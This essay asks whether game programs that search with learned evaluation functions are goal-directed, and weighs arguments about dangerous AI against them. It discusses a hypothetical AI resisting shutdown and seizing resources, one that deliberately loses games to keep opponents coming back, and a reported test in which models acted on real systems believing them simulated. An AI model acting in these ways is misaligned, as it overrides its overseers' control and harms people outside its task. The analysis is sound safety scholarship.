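# When does search with a learned evaluation function amount to goal-directed agency?

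## How a game program searches ahead and scores positions

A chess program chooses its move by generating positions that could arise later in the game, giving each a numerical score, and playing towards the best score it can secure against a good opponent. A strong program usually wins this way, which raises the question of whether it wants to win. The same question applies to any AI system that looks ahead and scores what it finds with a function learned from experience. The answer matters because several arguments about dangerous AI assume systems that pursue goals.

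*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out one of the first designs for a chess program. Shannon chose chess partly because the permitted moves and the "ultimate goal (checkmate)" are both sharply defined. That goal belongs in the first place to the rules, which assign every finished game a terminal outcome of win, loss or draw, whether or not anything inside the program corresponds to winning.

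### The game tree

A game tree is the branching set of positions that legal moves can reach from the present one. It has a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every legal reply, and so on until each line of play reaches a finished game. The tree for noughts and crosses is small. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of full move sequences at no more than 362,880. These sequences contain only 5,478 different legal positions, because many orders of play lead to the same board.

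A program that could search the whole game tree could play perfectly by working backwards from the finished games. It would score each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A position where the program is to move then takes the highest value that any move leads to, and a position where the opponent is to move takes the lowest. Shannon pointed out that every chess position must therefore be a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, so two players who knew these values could agree on the result without playing.

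Nobody can search every line of play in chess to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of forty moves a side gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The machine also couldn't store the right move for every position, since Shannon estimated that there are 10⁴³ positions and Plaat gives 10⁴⁷. Checkers, with around 10¹⁸ positions, was just small enough to solve. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Chess has no such proof, which would have to establish with mathematical certainty the result of perfect play from the starting position (Dornbusch, 2026, *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront «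 entièrement résolus »*).

### A number in place of the rest of the game

A game program follows lines of play to some depth, then applies an evaluation function to the positions it reaches. An evaluation function is a rule that gives a position a number for how good it is. The program uses that number instead of searching the tree below the position.

Shannon's illustrative rule scores a chess position mostly by adding up the values of each side's pieces. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each side also loses half a point for each badly placed pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook and Black has an extra knight and pawn, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1, and if White also has ten more legal moves than Black, it is +2. The same sum includes checkmate, the goal of the game,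 by giving the king a value of 200, which Shannon chose to outweigh everything else combined.

A rule like this can misjudge a position during an exchange of pieces. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula credits White with nine points that will be gone a move later. Shannon proposed applying the function only to quiet positions and leaving exchanges to search. Search here means generating possible future actions and their results and comparing them before acting. Plaat similarly explains that a program needs both parts, because an evaluation function misses what captures and threats are about to do, while search alone never gets to the end of the game.

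### Minimax, with numbers

Suppose the program has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores each of the four resulting positions from 0 (terrible for the program) to 1 (excellent).

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The highest score in the table is 0.6, and it lies behind move A. But the opponent chooses the reply, and a competent opponent will choose the one that leaves the program with 0.3. Move A is therefore worth 0.3, move B is worth 0.4 by the same reasoning, and the program plays B. This is the minimax rule: take the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the program moves. In a deeper tree the program repeats the alternation level by level, from the cut-off positions back up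 to the present one. For two levels it comes to

value of the best move = max over moves *i* of ( min over replies *j* of score(*i*, *j*) ).

If the 0.3 rises to 0.45 and the other scores stay the same, move A becomes worth 0.45, which beats 0.4, so the program plays A. Changing this one score changes the program's choice, even though the rules, the legal moves and the search procedure are unchanged. Raising the 0.6 to 0.99 instead would not change the choice, because the opponent would never allow that position.

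The choice also depends on what the rule assumes about the opponent. If it assumed random replies, A and B would each be worth 0.45 on average, so the program would score them equally. Some programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. This method, which Plaat dates to 2006, samples lines of play instead of trying them all, concentrates on the promising ones, and passes averages up the tree.

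The number of positions to evaluate grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. With 30 moves per position, looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, which Shannon estimated would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond each. Faster machines help. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second. Programs also save time with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. In the example, if the program examines B first and finds it worth 0.4, a single reply to A scored 0.3 is enough to rule out A, so the program never has to score the position worth 0.6.

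### Where the scores come from

A programmer can write the evaluation function by hand, as Shannon did, or a training procedure can set it from experience, which makes it a learned evaluation function. Shannon also considered a higher-level program that would adjust the function's coefficients based on game results, but he thought the methods then available were impractical.

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, showed that a version of the idea worked. Samuel's program started with the rules and a list of features that might matter, but no weights for them. After 8 to 10 hours of machine time, it could play better checkers than Samuel. It could also play against itself, now called self-play, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning.

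A program can score positions correctly and still fail to win. In checkers, two kings against one is a winning position almost regardless of where the pieces stand. Once Samuel's program had stored all of these positions as wins, every available move led to another winning score, so the scores didn't distinguish a move that made progress from one that wasted time. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing a score each time the program passed it one step back up the tree, so that near wins scored higher than distant ones. He called this a sense of direction and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it.

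Later programs replaced the weighted list with a neural network, a function that turns an input (here, a board) into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them to bring the outputs closer to some target. Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* described a network that started from random weights and learned backgammon only by playing itself. It reached a strong intermediate level from a raw description of the board, and came very close to the best human players when some hand-made features were added.

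The learning rule behind TD-Gammon, temporal-difference learning, is simple enough to work by hand. After each move, the program shifts its score for the previous position a little way towards its score for the present one:

new score = old score + learning rate × (next score − old score).

Let a win count as 1 and a loss as 0, and set the learning rate at 0.1. If the previous position stood at 0.50 and the present one stands at 0.60, the earlier score rises to 0.51. So far the program has only corrected one estimate by another. A fact comes in at the end of the game: if the last position before the finish stood at 0.70 and the program then wins, the terminal outcome, 1, takes the place of the next score, and 0.70 becomes 0.73. Over many games, results work their way back from the last moves to the earlier ones. (In a network the adjustment goes through the weights, so it also changes the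 scores of similar positions, including ones that have never come up.)

### Policies, values and models

A network can also propose moves instead of scoring positions. A policy network takes a position and gives each move a probability, for instance 70% for one knight move, 20% for a pawn push and the remaining 10% spread over all other moves. A program that simply played the most probable move would be choosing without searching, even if the move was good.

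Many programs produce both kinds of output from one network. The part that predicts how the game will end is called the value head. A search can use it as the evaluation function at the cut-off positions and use the policy output to choose which branches to focus on. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, works roughly this way.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research on people and machines, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) do not count high move quality alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning. Look-ahead means using information about specific future moves to choose the present one. Planning also requires forming sequences of future actions, judging them by their predicted results, and acting on that judgement. Their position seems right, because a policy network trained on millions of good games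 might produce the same move as a planner without doing either. It might also have learned to do some look-ahead internally, and the move alone would not show whether it had.

Reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards that follow actions, can be model-based or model-free. In most board games, the only reward is the final outcome. A model is anything that lets a system work out which state follows from which action, and model-based methods use one to find good actions by looking ahead. The rules of chess supply a perfect model. Where no rules are available, a system can try to learn a model from observation. Model-free methods learn scores or preferences directly from what happened after past actions. A commuter with a map can work out a new route, which someone who has only learned the best turn at each corner can't do from that knowledge alone.

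A program can easily combine model-free learning with model-based play. Temporal-difference learning is model-free because the update above needs only the positions that actually occurred. TD-Gammon learned to score positions this way, but when choosing a move, it used the rules of backgammon to compare the positions its legal moves would lead to and took the one with the best expected outcome. The label "model-free" therefore applies only to its learning.

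### Goal-directedness and agency, loosely

Goal-directedness is roughly the degree to which steering towards an outcome explains what a system does. Agency is a wider notion, in which a system pursues something by acting on its surroundings over time and choosing its own steps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves the word for persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, in surroundings that are not fully specified. A chess program generates courses of action, but its surroundings are fully specified, since they consist of 64 squares and a complete set of rules.

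Researchers disagree about how much we learn about a system by calling it goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats goal-directedness as central to agency and as something to evaluate both in behaviour and inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because it defines agency as behaviour and gives the same label to systems that work quite differently inside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a high reading shows only that a certain formal model fits the system well.

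Samuel's checkers program is a useful test of the loose definition. Its evaluation function gave credit for having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel noted that if the sign of that one term is reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and learning only makes it better at giving pieces away. We can explain both versions' behaviour about equally well as steering towards an outcome, even though the outcomes are opposite. The program had no part in choosing between them. Samuel fixed the sign by hand and described it as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

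## What arguments about dangerous AI require of a goal

A well-known argument about dangerous AI starts from a chess-playing robot. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that such a robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the robot would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. In this argument, a robot that aims to win at chess has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

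Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The number rises with every game the robot wins against a good player. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so staying unplugged scores very low. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, stopping the roboticist permanently scores better, and nothing in the utility function counts against murder. Money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to rob banks. It also has a reason to resist a programmer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

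Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed this logic, while very smart people kept disputing it angrily. The logic looks sound, but each of Omohundro's one-sentence versions begins with "If your goal is to play good chess", and most of the serious disagreement is about whether that condition holds for a given system.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general form of the argument instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. Survival is one such aim. Bostrom points out that even an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake has a reason to survive if its final goal concerns the future and it could help achieve that goal by still existing. Keeping its current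 final goals is another such aim, because an agent whose goals change will stop working toward the old ones. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can do something for instrumental reasons without feeling one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for most of the goals an agent might have from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue power. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* follows his analysis. The first claim could be true even if no AI system ever had a goal. To predict that a particular system will pursue power, we also have to assume that it will work out what would help it achieve its goals and then act on that.

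### The robot and an ordinary chess engine

Omohundro puts a lot into the robot at the outset. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it, and says that it makes no difference whether engineers build it from neural networks or anything else. An ordinary chess engine follows a different rule. We can write the two next to each other:

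engine: choose the legal move *m* with the highest score(position after *m*)

robot: choose the action *a* with the highest expected number of games won, given *a*

Suppose the robot estimates that it will win 900 more games if it stays on, and an engineer is walking over to unplug it. Guarding the plug would take time worth 20 wins and has a 50% chance of working. Guarding is worth 0.5 × 880 = 440 expected wins and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot guards the plug. The engine never makes this comparison, because it chooses only among legal moves and scores only board positions. More computing power would let it search deeper in the same game tree, which doesn't represent the engineer or the plug.

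The difference between the two rules shows what the argument requires of a goal. The following list, which neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives, comes from asking what must be true of the robot for each step of the argument to hold.

| Step in the argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The aim of winning games decides what the robot does. | Control of action: the represented objective in fact determines what the system does. |
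| The robot works out that a shutdown would cost it games, and changes its behaviour. | Sensitivity to outcomes: behaviour changes suitably when the outcome, the rules or the route to the outcome change. |
| What counts is how many games the robot really wins. | Content about the world: what the system scores is a state of the real world, not only a state of a game or a model. |
| The robot can guard a plug as well as move a bishop. | Open choice of means: the options it considers include actions outside the task as given. |
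| Games that have not started yet already count. | Persistence: the same objective guides behaviour over time and across situations. |

The argument also assumes that nothing else in the robot's utility function counts against harming people, but this assumption is about which goal the robot has, not whether it has one.

An ordinary engine has control of action, since changing a single score can change its move, as in the minimax example. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects that people define both the algorithm and the space it searches, so the goal of winning is theirs and the program has none. This confuses where an objective comes from with what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns against building superintelligent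 AI, distinguish the two in *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, IBM's engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, which Deep Blue wasn't trying to get for them. The program, rather than the engineers, searched the tree of possible moves and steered what happened on the chessboard.

Sensitivity to outcomes is harder to judge. An engine can answer any move its opponent plays, even one never played before in that position. But Omohundro's argument is about how a system responds to being switched off, and no position on the board includes an off switch. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah explains that when we say a system pursues a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances. "It will stop us from turning it off" is such a prediction. A table of stored answers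 can play perfect tic-tac-toe without supporting any prediction of this kind, since it would give the same answers if someone reversed the rules. An engine's record supports predictions about new positions on the board, but we have no grounds for extending them to situations outside the game, such as people trying to turn the engine off.

The engine clearly lacks content about the world. It gives a position the same score whether the position comes from a world championship game or a puzzle book. Omohundro noticed a version of this problem in the robot, which would keep an internal register of how many games it had won. If its utility function says only to make the number in the register as large as possible, the robot can skip the chess and increase the number directly. He recommends defining the utility function by what we want to happen in the world instead. That avoids the shortcut, but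 it also supplies the very thing that gives the robot a stake in its power supply. (The register might supply it too. A register is a physical object, so a robot that wanted a high number in it could have a reason to protect the machine that holds it.)

A chess engine has no open choice of means. Its output is a move from one square to another, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible outputs, plus a few for promoted pawns. In the discussion below an online essay called *Chess bots do not have goals*, a member of MIRI's staff argues that this is the whole reason chess programs are safe, because someone could list every possible output in advance and check whether any would kill people. No one can do this for a system that writes arbitrary text or computer code. The essay's author disagrees about the cause, arguing that a language model, which can output anything, could also learn to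 play good chess without acquiring any desire to win, because nothing in its training would reward one. Both may be right, since the staff member is describing what a system could do and the author is describing what it would try to do.

A system might also have many options and reject some of them outright. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important motivations for safety are those to reject options for rogue behaviour, and that these apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes. Omohundro was pessimistic about a similar idea in 2008. He argued that a system given a revulsion against changing its own code would treat the revulsion as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to do the forbidden work. His argument assumes that the revulsion is separate from the system's goal. A system that chose its actions partly by whether they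 broke a rule would have no reason to look for a way around the rule.

Persistence comes in degrees. An engine applies the same evaluation function at every move, so its choices within a game consistently favour positions that the function scores highly. The number it maximises is a score for the current position, and future games add nothing to it. In the calculation above, if the robot's utility function covered only the game in progress and the engineer waited for the game to end, the robot would gain nothing by guarding the plug. Bostrom's argument for survival likewise applies only to goals that extend into the future. Such goals need not last for years, however. An AI agent that receives a new task every morning could have a reason to resist a shutdown at noon.

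Omohundro expects systems that lack some of these properties to acquire them. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It can travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit it for money. An agent able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them, and a theorem in economics implies that, at the limit, it would behave as if it maximised expected utility. It would also write its utility function down explicitly so that later versions would not lose it. This argument adds less than it seems to, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, so consistent preferences alone do not give a system the goal of winning games in the real world. The argument also requires a system that can inspect and change itself for the sake of a goal, which a chess engine cannot do.

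### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Omohundro's robot has a goal from the start, but Soares argues that any AI system that gets good enough at long, difficult tasks will end up with one. He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. On this definition, succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same as wanting things. MIRI repeats the claim in its essay *The Problem*, which describes problem-solving over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online notes to a book Soares co-wrote, adds that this kind of wanting may or may not come with human-style feelings.

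Their reason is that a system can overcome obstacles only by steering towards its goal. No one can write a complete plan for a long task in advance, because the world is too large and unpredictable. Even for chess, a full list of what to play against every defence would be far too long to store. A player therefore has to look at what has happened and choose the next move with the same goal in mind. A system that changed its goal whenever something went wrong would seldom reach its original one.

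*The Road to Wanting* illustrates this with simpler cases. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in all kinds of weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it at the entrance and go in to inspect. Forty times, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, and each time the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. A wasp in another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept favouring animals whose strategies worked against a wider range of obstacles, and that the behaviour of such animals looks more and more like wanting. They do not claim to know what happened inside either wasp.

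The second half of the claim, which matters more for danger, is that a system may steer towards an outcome other than the one its developers trained it for. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which "designed" people for reproductive success and gave them a liking for sweet and fatty food. That liking was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. A capable AI system might likewise pursue something that was merely correlated with success during training. MIRI argues that an AI trying to move a ball up a hill would treat a person in its way, a shutdown, or an attempt to change its goal as an obstacle, just as it would a wall.

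One objection to arguments about dangerous AI is that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, since it can do the same for Y if asked. If this ability counts as wanting, people can change what the system wants by changing the question, and the arguments depend on people being unable to do that. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes the related objection that living things evolved a drive to survive, whereas a properly designed AI system has conditional goals that someone else controls.

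Defenders of Soares's view answer that no one can ask the question just once. To state a whole winning plan at the start of a chess game, a system would have to foresee every move by the opponent, so the user has to keep returning to it with new positions. Once someone connects the answers to actions and runs the process in a loop, the loop as a whole steers towards X, even if no part of it does so alone. That seems correct, and it means we should apply the five requirements to the whole loop and not only to the network in the middle. But it doesn't show that the loop would resist a change of question. That depends on persistence, and a system that is good at overcoming obstacles within a task may not treat the removal of the task as an obstacle. For example, a company can pursue a project for years through employees who would all drop it tomorrow if the board told them to.

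The disagreement is partly about words. In the behaviourist sense, a system that reliably completes a task wants to complete it by definition. It doesn't follow that the system will undermine tests and safety measures. For that, it would also need a goal that the user can't revise and available actions that can affect the tests, and the definition includes neither. Soares argues that we should expect both in very capable systems because skill at removing obstacles is general. This is an empirical bet about how the skill will develop. It is reasonable to worry about, but calling success at long tasks "wanting" doesn't help determine whether the bet is right.

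### The overturned board

A chess engine does nothing if someone overturns the board mid-game. *Chess bots do not have goals* lists similar cases. The engine does not insist that it has won when its opponent makes an illegal move, or make illegal moves itself. It does not try to frustrate human opponents, bait weaker ones into mistakes, or look for more games to win. Yet it plans many moves ahead and plays better than any human. This poses a dilemma for Soares's view. Either the engine counts as wanting to win, in which case wanting can be harmless and tells us little about what a system will do in the world, or it does not, in which case a system can carry out long plans without wanting anything.

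MIRI takes the first option and denies that it is a problem. The staff member who replied to the essay holds that chess programs do pursue a goal and are safe because they are not general. *The Problem* uses the chess engine Stockfish to show that an AI can pursue one end without distraction over a long game, and that goal-oriented behaviour is not enough for superintelligence. The fear is that a much more general system would be as relentless in the physical world as Stockfish is on the board. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, similarly suggests that people might build AI systems that aim for particular states of the world much as a chess program aims for checkmate.

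The main question is how far the engine's comparison of outcomes extends beyond legal play. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that many different utility functions would produce the same legal moves, and only a few of them would look like trying to win if other actions became possible. For example, two functions could both give 1 to a checkmate and 0 to a defeat, but differ on whether a frightened opponent's resignation gets 1 or 0. An engine that can only move pieces would play the same way under either function, so no amount of training on legal moves could distinguish them. The essay concludes that there is no reason to expect training to produce the function that rewards winning by threats.

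MIRI also holds that training on a task does not determine what a system will aim for elsewhere, but expects that a sufficiently capable system will aim robustly for something. A chess engine is poor evidence for or against that expectation, because it can only play chess, so we can't observe what it would aim for if it could do anything else. It does demonstrate that long-range steering is possible within a fixed set of moves, which is all the MIRI staff member claims.

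### "Computers Don't Want"

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects the vocabulary of wanting altogether. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he describes computing as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes to a memory, produces an output and has no desires. Rice's theorem nevertheless proves that no general method can predict such a machine's behaviour from its code. Fortnow thinks that people mistake this complexity for agency. When an AI system does seem to pursue goals, he attributes that to its training.

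Readers of the post asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, a system can follow low-level instructions and still have desires, as people do. Another reader mentioned the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. The legal scholar Peter Salib takes this approach in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026). His argument is no weaker if every mention of an AI's goals or fears is a metaphor, as long as the system acts as if it had them. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another supplement to the book, describes the opposite of the mistake Fortnow has in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that Garry Kasparov expected a machine's chess to feel mechanical because he believed that good chess needed intuition and imagination.

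These replies succeed against the claim that machines cannot have goals because they follow instructions. A machine's instructions may tell it to compare the results of its actions and take the best, as Omohundro's robot does, and following them will then include preventing people from unplugging it. Fortnow's criticism of the book's structure is harder to dismiss. He observes that the book argues in one chapter that we can reason about AI as though it had desires, and afterwards treats superintelligent AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest. An "as if" description is reliable only where its predictions have been tested. The prediction that an engine will play as if it wanted to win has held up in millions of tests on the board, but the description fails the first test off the board, because the engine does nothing to stop someone from switching it off.

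### A goal confined to a game

People sometimes take comfort in the idea that a goal inside a game or simulation can do no harm outside it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* defends a strict version of this idea. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the space its designers gave it to search, so the program could never pursue that goal outside that space. The paper says that imagining a program with a wider search space begs the question, since it would be no surprise if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants were taught chess and killed its opponent.

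This is right for an ordinary chess engine for two reasons, but one can hold without the other. The engine scores only board positions, so it lacks content about the world, and it outputs only moves, so it lacks open choice of means. A general AI agent given the task of winning a game on a computer may have a goal just as narrow as the engine's but many more options. *ASI will likely be misaligned* notes that these include hacking the opposing chess engine as well as moving a piece. Developers already give AI agents the ability to run commands because it makes them useful, so such options don't have to be invented for a thought experiment.

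A system whose goal concerns only a game or simulation can still cause harm if its actions affect the real world. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that its Claude models, told during security tests that they were in a simulation, had acted on real outside systems. The models tended to disregard or misread the evidence that the systems were real, but showed no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. This kind of harm requires a system that steers well, can act on the real world, and is wrong about, or disregards, what its actions affect. Its goal need not be about the real world or outlast the task. Omohundro's argument, in which a system protects itself in order to bring about later outcomes, requires all five conditions, but a system can be dangerous without meeting them all.

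Conversely, suppose that a chess program had the goal of winning many real games over the coming year, but could still only move pieces. It could not physically stop anyone from unplugging it, but it might use legal moves to let a weak opponent win now and then, so that the person kept coming back and it could win more games later. Someone who watched only one game might see just a careless move. Limiting the program's outputs would make it far less dangerous, but it would still have a goal about the world.

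Even an ordinary engine can affect the computer it runs on. A deep search uses memory, and an operating system that runs short of memory may shut down other programs to free some. If a learned component decided how far to extend the search, and training rewarded the wins that came from the extra memory, it could come to favour searches that cause these shutdowns, without representing the other programs or having any aim regarding them. An engineer could prevent this by capping the engine's memory, without settling whether the engine had a goal.

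## Is the score a goal, a prediction or a shortcut?

A chess engine's score controls its moves, but the score might be the program's goal, a prediction of how the game will end, or a shortcut that saves the program from searching to the end. The answer depends partly on how much the designers rely on the rules of the game, and three well-known programs differ in this.

### Stockfish, AlphaZero and MuZero

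In Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, the rules determine which position follows from a move, when the game is over and who has won. The program has to estimate how good a position is before the game ends. The version that won a computer championship in 2016 scored positions with a weighted sum of handmade features such as king safety and pawn structure, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Since 2020 a small neural network has scored them. Either way, the estimate is a shortcut. Stockfish can already do without it in some endgames by looking up the best move in a table that covers every position with six or fewer pieces.

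AlphaZero's value head estimates the value of each position as a number *v* between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. AlphaZero still uses the rules of the game to generate the positions in its search, detect when a game has ended and score the result.

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, also learns its own model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three functions. A representation function turns the board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function computes the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move. A prediction function estimates a value and move probabilities from any hidden state. MuZero uses the real rules only to list the legal moves in the present position. Deeper in the search tree, it can consider illegal moves, and it can play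 on past checkmate because it doesn't check there whether the game is over.

| Program | What produces the next position in the search | What scores a finished game in the search | What scores an unfinished game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | rules | rules | estimate |
| AlphaZero | rules | rules | value head |
| MuZero | learned model | value head | value head |

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a version of MuZero with an extra network that turned hidden states back into pictures of the board. In one search tree for Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, Black completed a row of five and White then completed one too. The game was already over, and White's row did not change the predicted result. In general, the predictions stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The tree also contained a stone placed on an occupied point,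 which the extra network rendered as a blur.

MuZero can still play well because its model only has to support good predictions of results and good choices of moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model "value-equivalent" and notes that a model can be bad at reconstructing pictures but still good for making decisions. Searching further therefore only gives MuZero more predictions, so its value is not a shortcut in the way that Stockfish's estimate is.

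### How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns from the game

AlphaZero builds its search tree one position at a time, with 800 passes per move during training. On each pass the program walks down the tree from the present position. At every step it takes the move with the highest

average value + 1.25 × prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move).

The prior is the probability that the policy output gives the move, and the total counts visits to all the moves available there. The average value favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus for moves that the policy output rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate. (Schrittwieser and colleagues give this formula for MuZero, with constants they took over from AlphaZero. The 1.25 also grows very slowly with the number of visits, which makes no difference in a small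 example.)

Suppose the program has two moves, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3, and has visited each once. With a loss as 0 and a win as 1, A's average stands at 0.50 and B's at 0.60. The next three passes might go like this:

| Pass | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | Move explored | Value found | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 + 0.62 = 1.12 | 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 | A | 0.20 | A: 0.35 |
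| 2 | 0.35 + 0.51 = 0.86 | 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92 | B | 0.66 | B: 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.35 + 0.58 = 0.93 | 0.63 + 0.25 = 0.88 | A | 0.35 | A: 0.35 |

On the first pass the program explores A, even though B has the better average, because the policy output is higher for A. A then scores poorly, so the program explores B on the second pass. On the third pass it returns to A, because A's bonus grew when the program visited B.

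Each pass ends at a position new to the tree. The value head scores that position, or the program uses the game's result if the game is over. The program then includes the score in the running average of every move on the path. It reverses the score for the opponent's moves, so a position that scores 0.2 for one side scores 0.8 for the other.

In matches AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, and in training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. After the three passes above it would play A, which has three visits to B's two, although B has a much better average. With 800 passes and similar values, about nine in ten visits would go to B. As the search gets longer, the choice of move therefore depends less on the policy output and more on the values.

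When the game ends, AlphaZero learns from it by adjusting the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + a small penalty on large weights.

Here *z* is the actual result, **π** is the share of visits each move received and **p** is the list of priors. If the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If nine visits in ten went to B, the second term is 1.12 with the old priors of 0.7 and 0.3. It would fall to 0.33 if the priors matched the visits.

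This formula does not reward winning. A network that lost every game and always predicted a loss would score perfectly on the first term, and the second term only rewards imitating the search. AlphaZero learns to win because its search rule adds the average value instead of subtracting it. The search therefore tends to select moves with good forecasts, and the policy output learns to propose those moves. Reversing that sign for both players would produce a program good at losing, much like Samuel's give-away checkers player.

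### Belief, desire and the value head

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by asking what should change when they fail to match the world. In a well-known 1957 example, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change the basket's contents, whereas a detective who wrote "butter" should change his record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's record. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, draws the same contrast mathematically, with perception changing the belief to fit the world and action changing the world to fit the goal.

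By this standard, the value head counts as a belief during training, because training changes *v* when *v* and *z* disagree. Like most beliefs, the forecast also has more than one use. Besides helping to choose good moves, it determined when AlphaZero resigned in its match against Stockfish, which it was set to do when the forecast fell to 5%. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) retrained a network from Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, and used the value head's uncertainty to set how randomly the network picked moves in practice games.

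In the search, however, the value head functions more like a desire. The search favours moves with higher *v*, so the program acts to change the board until the score is good. Someone who saw only the search, and not how the network had learned, would reasonably describe *v* as what the program is trying to maximise.

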